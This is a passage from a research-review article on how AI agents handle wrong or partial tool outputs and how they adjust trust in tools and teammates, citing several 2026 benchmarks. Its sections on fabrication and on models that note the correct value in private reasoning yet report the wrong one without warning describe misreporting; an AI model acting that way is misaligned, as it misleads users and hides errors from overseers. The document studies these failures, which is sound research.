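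*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) describes a hypothetical market in which shopping agents buy verified facts about products in this way. To find a used car for under £9,000, an agent might pay £0.25 for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for the detailed records. It would put £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looked promising. For a replacement belt costing £15 to £35, it would spend a few pence at most. The agent stops buying when the next fact is worth less than its price. The prices are illustrative and the proposal is untested. Still, it is sensible to buy the cheap, decisive facts first, since a bad answer makes the expensive inspection unnecessary.

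Seeing its budget also helps the agent. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a web-research agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a running display of the tool calls it had used and those it had left. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent answered 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 10.3% without the display. Without the display, it needed a limit of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%, and each question cost 9.9 cents, compared with 6.8 cents with the display and the lower limit. These calls were searches for answers rather than checks on a source, so the result doesn't show whether language models choose the right checks.

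### The cost of deciding

An agent also uses resources to decide which check to buy. Liu and colleagues therefore count both the tool calls and the text that the model processes and produces. If a check costs a tenth of a cent, a language model's reasoning about it could easily cost more than the check itself.

The calculation grows quickly when checks interact. According to Wang and colleagues, valuing m checks with k possible results each takes up to about mk evaluations if the agent looks one check ahead, and m²k² if it looks two ahead. For ten checks with two results each, that is 20 and 400. Ordinary software can do this almost instantly, but a language model would need a lot of computation to reason through 400 cases in text. AMV-Guard looks two checks ahead only if no single check seems worth running. The researchers used an exact planner only for comparison, and its work grows with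 the whole tree of possible checks and results.

More thinking, like more checking, is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. A perfect $2 check on the large invoice pays for itself at any p between about 0.2% and 90%. If the agent's rough estimate is 3%, it gains nothing by working out whether the true figure is 2% or 5%. The operator can calculate such ranges for typical invoices, so the agent only has to compare two numbers before each payment. The agent can save longer deliberation for unusual payments, large sums and estimates close to a threshold.

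### Where the formulas leave room for judgment

The formulas produce bad decisions when their estimates are bad. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the raw confidence scores attached to the agent's memories, it made no checks, and 66% of cases ended in a harmful action. They then kept the same rule for deciding when to check, but changed the estimate of p by using past cases to convert the scores into realistic error probabilities. With all the available data, the harmful share fell to zero.

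How precisely the agent must estimate p depends on the check. At a price of $5, a perfect check on the large invoice is worth buying when p is between 0.5% and 75%, but a 90% reliable check is worth buying only when p is between 0.8% and 11%. The check's reliability is also an estimate. If the check uses the same feed as the API, it may pass the API's wrong rates much more often than you would expect from its general record.

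The loss L is often harder to estimate, because a rare disaster can dominate the average. If one wrong payment in a hundred leads a supplier to cancel a contract worth $100,000, that adds $1,000 to L, and at p = 1% the check is worth $19.80 instead of $9.80. Wang and colleagues note that someone may have to set the losses by hand, and that a mistake there changes the threshold between acting and declining without any warning. They recommend that the people who set these figures document them and have them audited.

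The chance that the API will change is the least certain estimate. In the example, Dodge's plan pays for itself if the API changes at least once in nine years, but the company can't tell from two years of stable service whether changes are that frequent. It has to decide how much to pay for protection without having seen a change.

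## Do current AI agents notice when a tool returns wrong data?

An agent can use the methods described so far only if it considers that a tool's answer might be wrong. In experiments published in 2026, agents usually reacted to error messages but often accepted wrong answers that looked normal. Some reported the wrong answer even after working out the right one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) traces the question to a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, in which language models often accepted the results of a deliberately faulty calculator.

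Researchers in these experiments create the faults themselves, usually with a program that alters the tool's reply before it reaches the agent. They therefore know the right answer and can compare runs with and without the fault.

### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents use simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. In each faulty trial, exactly one tool call went wrong. Three kinds of fault were loud: the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter name. In the quiet kind, the tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Six models completed 1,920 trials, including some without a fault. Another language model, which wasn't told which trials contained faults, read what the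 agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool did | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timed out | 379 | 91.6% |
| Disappeared | 273 | 91.2% |
| Rejected a parameter name | 284 | 91.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Worked normally | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three loud faults, and in 58.8% of trials with quiet failures. Part of the 58.8% reflects a general tendency to find fault, because agents also reported a problem in more than a quarter of the trials in which the tool had worked (last row).

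The two rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.588/0.268, or about 2.2. Suppose 5% of a tool's normal-looking results are wrong. If the agent says something is wrong, the probability of an error rises to only about 10%, and if it says nothing, the probability falls to about 3%. By comparison, finding a wrong exchange rate when checking the exchange-rate API multiplied the odds of a regime change by 40. An operator will therefore learn little about quiet failures from the agent's own remarks.

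These figures are approximate. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both coded, and the 58.8% has a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 71%. An agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026. Kraishan reports that on ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tasks offer several alternative tools, agents also recovered least often from failures without an error signal.

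### When a tool returns only part of the data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested four models on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. The researchers graded the final answer of each of 2,100 runs as correct, as an honest failure (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data, or gave no result), or as a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact). The table shows four of the faults.

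| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The request times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| The tool requires a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| The system denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the real total was $48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it received but wrongly assumed that they were the whole file, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for its answer.

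A follow-up test changed only the reply, keeping the task and the failing call the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply was partial and misleading, 19.8% when it was empty, and 16.0% when it was a message that the data was unavailable. The fabrication rate therefore depends on the content of the reply as well as the point at which the failure occurs.

In 91% of the runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. These faults were persistent, so repeating the call would have returned the same bad data, but the agent could have found the answer another way in every task.

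DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of all faulty runs, compared with 19% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models. But DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27% of its runs with the partial-data fault. The average for this fault was 38.3%, which probably understates how often models fabricate answers when they receive partial data, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the reply had only one row.

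### How often agents adopt a wrong answer

The largest comparison of models comes from Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They tested 14 models with three tools and changed only the part of each reply that mattered for the answer:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. The altered search results gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz in place of the current one.
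- **A sub-agent.** Another language model supplied summaries of papers and novels, with one main claim replaced by a false one.
- **A code executor.** This tool runs code that the agent writes. The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems, and the altered results were too large or too small by a factor of up to two. Half of them also had the wrong sign.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent received the false content and used it in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on only those items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

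| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The averages combine very different results across models and tools. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the wrong results and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%, although both could solve about 93% of the problems without the tool. But Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the false search answers, so a model that rejects most wrong results from one tool may still accept most of those from another.

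Most of the 14 were small or inexpensive models. The researchers therefore also tested four stronger ones on 90 of the search questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models still adopted about half of the false answers. Each question was run only once, so the figures are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

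Agents did reject many of the less plausible errors. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the 14 models adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. In the arithmetic problems, they adopted 56.3% of the wrong results that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. An exchange rate that is off by a few percent would be harder to spot than any of these errors.

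The models also adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). Some difference is reasonable, because a model's memory of a recent fact may be out of date. But even on questions they could answer correctly on their own, the models adopted the false answer more than half the time in both groups. For example, all 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit.

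How a wrong result reaches the agent can greatly affect whether the agent adopts it. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong results from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user stated them in the question, perhaps because the models then did the calculation themselves. With web search there was no such gap, and models adopted 77.4% of the false answers when the user supplied the search results. Yang and colleagues caution that the two conditions differ in more than presentation, since the agent could call a tool in only one of them.

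Errors also spread when agents combine tools. In tasks that required looking up a fact and using it in a calculation, six models gave the right final answer in more than 98% of runs when the tools returned correct results, but in only 20% to 26% when both tools returned wrong ones.

### Noticing an error and reporting it anyway

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that six of the models wrote before giving a wrong answer. The full text was available for two Qwen3 models. When the larger one adopted a wrong result from the code executor, it had mentioned a conflict or something suspicious in 96% of cases and had stated the correct value in 64%. For the smaller one, the figures were 88% and 73%. Yet the larger model warned the user in only 7% of these cases and the smaller one never did, so an operator who read only the final answers would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

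The 96% and 88% figures include remarks about rounding or formatting, so they overstate how often the models suspected a real error. The share of cases in which they stated the correct value is a better measure. The GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 14% of such cases, but their provider releases only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such remarks. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of final answers that repeated false content from a search or calculation included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, which gave most of the warnings, the share was 1.5%.

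The models' internal activity also differed between correct and incorrect results, even when they accepted both. The researchers recorded this activity in three models just after a calculation came back, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the result. A simple statistical classifier used the recordings to separate correct results from incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.993. This doesn't prove that the models recognised an error, because the altered numbers may have looked unusual for another reason, such as having more digits.

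This gap between noticing an error and correcting it is the reason Kraishan scored three steps separately:

1. Noticing: the agent treats the result as a problem.
2. Replanning: its next action differs from the one that failed.
3. Recovery: it leaves the simulated services in the same state as the same model did in a run without a fault.

A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that never noticed the problem from one that noticed it but couldn't work around it. The first agent needs help noticing such problems, while the second needs another tool or more permissions.

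Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act, with ordinary versions from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models noticed the problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate, so the separate scores show differences that a success rate would have hidden.

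Other experiments suggest that reasoning helps. Yang and colleagues found that turning it on lowered the larger Qwen3 model's adoption rate from 75.7% to 57.7% with web search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with the code executor. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, making agents act without first writing out their reasoning raised the share of fabricated answers from 17.3% to 25.6%. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kraishan could count only problems that an agent mentioned, and Yang's traces show that a reasoning model can identify an error in its private text and leave it out of its reply. Kraishan also compared only three pairs of models, and the difference in noticing was clearest in one of them.

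Agents sometimes act differently when given the same task twice, so recovery rates also need a baseline. Two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a quiet failure, agents reached the expected state 60.4% of the time, so the wrong value seems to have done little damage. However, this measure covers only what the agent changed in the simulated services, so it would not detect an agent telling the user a wrong balance. Losing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

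For the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often than those that didn't, but this link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. The overall recovery rates, 55.6% for agents that noticed a problem and 55.7% for those that didn't, are misleading because quiet failures were both harder to notice and easier to recover from than the loss of a tool.

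### When the correct data is still available

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents that always had a way to find the right answer if they suspected an error. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, agents answer questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program alters the result of the agent's calculation, for example by attaching the highest figure to the wrong store, but leaves the table unchanged. In the main test, it altered only the first relevant result, so the agent could find the right answer by calculating again or looking at the table's rows.

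A GPT model running in three agent frameworks solved 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when the tool results were correct, and 59% to 67% when they were altered. The altered results reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs, so the success rate in those runs was probably even lower.

A smaller comparison on 34 numerical tasks shows how much depends on the model and the framework.

| Framework | GPT-5.4 mini, correct results | GPT-5.4 mini, altered results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, altered results |
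|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 32% | 100% | 68% |
| smolagents | 97% | 62% | 97% | 85% |
| AutoGen | 100% | 53% | 100% | 82% |

All six combinations look equally good when tools return correct results, but when the results are altered, the same GPT model solves nearly twice as many tasks in one framework as in another. An operator therefore can't predict how an agent will handle wrong data from its score on working tools, or from a test of the same model in a different framework.

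Tao and Yin also recorded whether agents checked before answering. In LangGraph, GPT-5.4 mini gave the altered answer without checking or remarking on it in 79% of the runs where an alteration reached it, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the program kept altering results, some agents ran a check and still gave the wrong answer, because the program could corrupt the check as well.

The tables had at most 12 rows, so an agent could check many of the answers by reading the rows. In a real company database, it would have to write another query, and a fault in the database connection could affect that query too.

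### Worse than having no tool

A wrong result can cancel the benefit of using a tool, and it can also make an agent's answers worse than those it would give from memory. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by including a condition in which the agent called its tool as usual but received no evidence and had to answer from memory. Every condition used the same instructions, available actions and eight-step limit.

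Their main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They scored answers with F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In the misleading condition, the agent kept receiving paragraphs from pages it had not asked for. The table also includes FEVER, in which the agent judges whether a claim is true, and a small test with a calculator whose results were wrong by about 10%.

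| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator (accuracy) | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

In every row, the agent would have done better with no results than with misleading ones. Comparing only the first and last columns would have shown that bad data hurts, but not that the agent should have ignored the tool.

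Not all of this damage comes from agents believing false information. With misleading results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests that it often searched until it ran out. In FEVER, an agent can label a claim as supported, refuted or undecided, so random guessing would beat 11%. Many of these runs probably ended without a usable answer or with the agent declining to commit to one. A better test of misplaced trust gave Qwen2.5-7B pages on a related topic that didn't contain the answer. It scored 9.5, still far below the 22.3 it scored without any results.

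Another limitation is that Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and the version of GPT-4o used all date from 2024, so they were about two years old when the paper appeared. The experiment shows that a tool can have negative value, but not how often this happens with current models.

The damage also depended on whether the bad results continued. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored when every result was correct. For an agent that keeps searching, an isolated error is therefore much less harmful than a regime change, which makes later results unreliable too. In Qwen2.5-7B's runs, more hedging after the first result was associated with failure rather than recovery.

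### Isn't it usually right to trust a tool?

One could object that these experiments penalise sensible behaviour. Tools supply information a model doesn't have, and they are usually right. In many of the tests, every relevant result was wrong, and the agent had little or no past record that would have given it reason to doubt the tool. An agent that always followed its tools would do badly in those tests even though it would do well in almost every other situation.

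Yang and colleagues introduced the override rate because they accept that a high adoption rate doesn't by itself show too much trust. If a model answers a question correctly without the tool and wrongly with it, lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

The override rate doesn't fully resolve the objection, though, because the agent doesn't know which of its own answers are right. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time, a search tool is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one is right, it is the tool about 94% of the time. An agent with no other information should therefore follow the tool whenever the two disagree, which would make its override rate 100%.

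But an agent usually has other information, because it can be surer of some answers than of others. If it is 99% sure of its own answer and the tool is right 95% of the time, the agent is right in about 84% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. The most convincing evidence of misplaced trust is therefore that agents accepted errors they had good reason to reject. However reliable a search engine is, "11" is not a believable name for a chancellor, and the product of two positive numbers is never negative. Agents that followed the tool could also have mentioned the disagreement at little risk, but they hardly ever did.

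Tests need runs without a fault because an agent that complained about every result would catch every quiet failure. A baseline from such runs, like Kraishan's 26.8%, is needed to tell how much of an agent's apparent vigilance is indiscriminate. In the HotpotQA test, rejecting every result would also have reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44.8 to 22.3 when the search tool was working.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how reliable a tool must be to be worth following. If a share q of tasks get correct results and the rest get misleading ones, the agent does better with the tool when

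q × (score with correct results) + (1 − q) × (score with misleading results) > score with no results

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B should follow the search tool only if q, the share of tasks for which the tool works, is above 44%. For GPT-4o, q must be above 79%, because GPT-4o could answer many more of the questions from memory. If the tool began to work for only 60% of tasks, Qwen2.5-7B should keep following it and GPT-4o should stop. Better models may therefore need more reliable tools, at least for questions they can answer themselves.

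A purchasing agent can't recall an exchange rate that was set this morning, so if it doubts the rate the API returns, its alternative is to hold the payment. For the large invoice considered earlier, the API is worth following without a check only if it is right more than 98% of the time.

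## Do current AI agents revise their trust when a source's record changes?

In most of the experiments described so far, the agent had no record that could have made it doubt the tool. Three other experiments from 2026 gave agents such a record. In one, tools failed after working for many turns. In another, agents had a teammate who sometimes made mistakes. The third compared agents' decisions about imperfect partners with the best possible decisions.

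### When the working tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Each agent handled 90 requests to arrange a meeting, which required finding a free slot. Three groups of five tools could look up slots, but only one group worked at a time, and the tools' names and descriptions didn't show which. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye split each run into three copies, each with a different working group (A, B or C). After turn 65, Ye split the two copies in which the working group had changed in the same way. The copies that kept the same working group served as a control.

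Ye used three main measures:

- The target share is the fraction of an agent's lookup calls that go to the working group after a shift.
- Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the target shares for all the shifts so far. An agent with shares of 60% and 50% scores 0.30.
- The completion rate is the share of turns in which the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the supporting tools the task requires, and takes no forbidden action, such as sending an email unasked.

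The table shows what happened when C, which had never worked before, became the working group at turn 41. Each model had 16 runs.

| Model | Target share | Set-shifting accuracy | Turns completed | Turns completed if B kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17% | 0.06 | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 0.38 | 66% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 0.15 | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 0.14 | 87% | 98% |

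In 50% to 66% of the periods between shifts, the first three models called the same combination of groups on every turn. GPT-5.5 did this in only 9% of periods. It usually found the working group but kept calling the others too.

One DeepSeek run committed to group A at the start and ignored both later shifts. On each turn it called two tools from A, noted that they had failed, and drafted the message with times from a time-zone tool. A MiMo run made eight calls to groups A and B at turn 41 without trying C. The agent took the failures to mean that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email saying so.

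The tools in this test return an error when they fail. Tools in the working group never fail, so an agent can tell from a single failure that the tool's group has stopped working, without doing the hidden-state calculation. The test therefore measures whether agents adapt, and gives little evidence about whether they would detect a failure that returned no error. Ye also tried a clearer error message, saying the tool was temporarily unavailable. This hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though each model had only four or five runs.

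GPT-5.5's accuracy score is low partly because of how Ye defined the measure. An agent that called one tool from every group on every turn would complete all the tasks, but its target share would be 33% and its accuracy after two shifts only 0.11. DeepSeek scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on accuracy while completing far fewer turns. GPT-5.5's target share was only 52% even when B kept working, so it was not calling several groups just in reaction to the latest change.

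Calling several groups can be sensible if a failed request would have serious consequences or if the agent needs to compare answers. Ye accepts that complete focus on one group is not always desirable. In this test, however, an agent could be safe with fewer calls by staying with the group that worked last and trying the others only after a failure. With one call per group tried, it would complete every turn and have a target share of at least 25/27, or 93%, over the 25 turns after a shift. This method wouldn't work with quiet failures, because the agent would never receive the signal to switch.

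How much an agent hedges also depends on how the operator describes the tools. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when they were presented as rival providers. Telling the models directly to switch after a failure also helped two of the four.

Ye repeated part of the test with Claude Opus 4.8, in six runs. The model completed 99% of turns after the shift to C, with a target share of 34%, much like GPT-5.5. When A became the working group again, its target share rose to 97%. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo also behaved similarly in a different agent framework, so the behaviour doesn't seem to come from the software around the models.

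Other experiments have found early commitment of this kind. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents delegate 50 tasks in a row to one of two peers. Across 30 runs, each model tended to choose the better peer either almost always or almost never, because it committed within the first few rounds and didn't reconsider. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When the options were equally good, the models typically had learning rates between 0.09 and 0.22 and nearly always chose the option with the higher estimate. An option that was lucky early on could therefore keep its lead for a long time.

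People may be better than AI agents at revising their trust. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people adapted better than language models when the rewards of four options drifted over 300 rounds. The models tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now several generations old.

### Paying to check a teammate

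An agent can also show trust by not paying for a check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust this way in a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each agent solves one part of a four-part password. It can see who has endorsed the answers to the other parts, but not the answers themselves. In each round it can do one of three things:

- It can pass.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
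- It can volunteer a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

Agents A, B and C ran on the model being tested. The fourth, D, followed a script that set which games it answered wrongly. The agents kept a summary between games, so they could learn about D. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. This separates trust from general caution, because a model that always checks little will do so without memory too.

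| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable D | After D failed in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D, without memory | Same share after D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
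| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by about 40%, but Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether this drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed its behaviour.

Agents trusted D less when it failed after establishing a good record. If D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus made 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet made 2.87 instead of 2.20, excluding the games in which D was wrong. A single failure in the first game had less consistent effects. GPT-5.1 and Opus checked at rates between their trusting and memoryless levels, and Gemini Pro returned to its memoryless level. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a D that never failed.

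After that single failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the team. But multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D gives about half a check of D per game for each of GPT-5.1, Opus and Sonnet. The Claude models differed mainly in making about one more check per game on teammates who had made no errors.

This wider checking may be less unfair to the innocent teammates than it looks, because the agents are never told that D was wrong. They have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from a volunteer's death, which shows only that some part of the password was wrong. After two failures in a row, when the evidence against D was stronger, both Claude models directed more than half their checks at D.

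Models generally regained trust more slowly than they had formed it. They did less extra checking as D kept giving correct answers, but by the end of the 11 games most still checked D more than they checked a D with a clean record.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never formed trust, had the lowest score in every scenario. Across the scenarios in which D failed at least once, it made 5.61 checks and volunteered a password only 0.86 times per game. Its survival rate was 44%, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths occurred in rounds when nobody volunteered. Wrong passwords caused almost none of its deaths, compared with 32% of GPT-5.1's.

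These scores depend on the rules of the game, in which waiting can kill any member of the team but a wrong password kills only the volunteer. For the purchasing agent's large invoice, waiting costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, so the same caution would do much less harm. Within the game, the best policy also depended on the partner. Gemini Pro earned almost as much as GPT-5.1 when D was always right (3.79 coins per game against 3.80), but less than Sonnet when D failed in the first two games (1.92 against 2.71).

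### Do clustered failures justify lasting suspicion?

Chen also varied the timing of the failures. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so the timing mainly affected whom these models checked.

Chen argues that this behaviour departs from counting evidence, since both schedules contain two failures and the second failure is more recent when the two are spread out. But in the earlier hidden-state model, errors close together are stronger evidence of a bad regime than errors far apart, so the AI models may have been reasoning correctly about a partner whose reliability can change.

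The table compares three ways of calculating suspicion before each game. The first uses the Beta estimate of the chance that D's next answer is wrong. The other two start with a 1% probability that D is in a bad regime, with 60% accuracy, rather than a good one, with 99% accuracy, and recalculate that probability before each game. In the last row, D has a 5% chance per game of switching regimes. The averages cover only the games in which D was right, as Chen's do.

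| Method | Average, failures in games 1 and 2 | Average, failures in games 1 and 5 | Before game 11, failures in games 1 and 2 | Before game 11, failures in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 42% | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| Two regimes, no switching | 64% | 41% | 23% | 23% |
| Two regimes with switching | 50% | 46% | 18% | 30% |

All three methods, including the plain count, give a higher average for the clustered failures, because when the failures are spread out, three of the nine games in the average take place before the second failure. A higher average alone therefore doesn't show that the models did something other than count.

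The later games are better evidence for Chen's argument. His game-by-game charts show that both Claude models kept concentrating on D after clustered failures but lost much of that focus after spread ones. None of the three methods predicts this difference. Allowing for regime changes makes the mismatch worse, because the agent should give more weight to the failure in game 5 and less to those in games 1 and 2. Clustered errors justify more suspicion immediately after the second error, but by game 11 their effect has had longer to fade. If the agent starts with a 10% suspicion instead of 1%, even the average is higher for the spread failures (66% against 55%).

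Chen suggests that the agents carried a simplified account from game to game, which described D as unreliable after two adjacent failures but not after two scattered ones. This would fit with their use of written summaries as memory. The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from two models, with ten runs per schedule. The agents may also have missed some of D's failures, possibly more in one schedule than in the other.

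People are sensitive to runs of events too. Yu and Cohen's *Sequential effects* describes experiments in which people respond faster when a new event continues a recent pattern, even if the sequence is random. According to Wilder, Jones and Mozer, Yu and Cohen's model explains this as rational for someone who expects the environment to change. The same argument could justify a strong first reaction to D's two failures, but not suspicion that outlasts the effect of a more recent failure.

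### When the best decision can be calculated

Chen's game measures how much agents check, but not whether they check the right amount. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which the best action can be calculated exactly. Each scenario has three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or use a more expensive alternative. The prompt includes the fees, losses and all relevant probabilities.

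In one scenario, a partner's ability may change between jobs. The partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or bad. A failure on the last job costs 12, and using a backup that always succeeds costs 3.5.

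If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. Allowing for the update lowers it to

0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%

The last job then has a 73.5% chance of success, so delegating it costs an average of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, slightly less than the backup. If the first job fails, the last job's chance of success drops to 51%, delegating it costs an average of 5.88, and the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job makes no difference, because the partner's ability at Y is independent of its ability at X.

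Seven models chose the best action in 80.9% to 99.0% of decisions. The table also covers 74 scenarios in which an agent could pay to check one of two partners before work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Checking was worth the money in 42 of these scenarios but not in the other 32.

| Model | Best action chosen | Needless checks (out of 32) | Useful checks skipped (out of 42) |
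|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 8 |

Overall, the models bought a needless check 48% of the time and skipped a useful one 7% of the time. Of the 108 needless checks, 107 were on the partner who would stay unchanged. This choice has some logic, because what an agent learns about that partner remains true, while a result about the other is obsolete once that partner is replaced. But the information was worth less than it cost. In 61 of the 108 cases, the formula for the value of a check would have given zero even before the fee, because no result could have reduced the later costs.

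Some of these mistakes raised the expected cost only slightly. In one scenario, six of the seven models ran a check that cost 0.30 but reduced later costs by only 0.046. This raised the total expected cost by 2.5%, from about 10.01 to 10.26.

The models usually reacted to evidence in the right direction. Chu and Huang also showed them 36 pairs of histories and asked for one decision after each history. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice in exactly the pairs where they should have. But their choices were not always the best ones. In one pair, the best response was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even safer guaranteed contract after the failure.

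In a test on 24 scenarios, giving Haiku the exact probability of each possible state of the partner led it to correct six wrong decisions but make five new mistakes. These models seem to have had trouble both working out how reliable the partner was and using those probabilities to choose the cheapest action.

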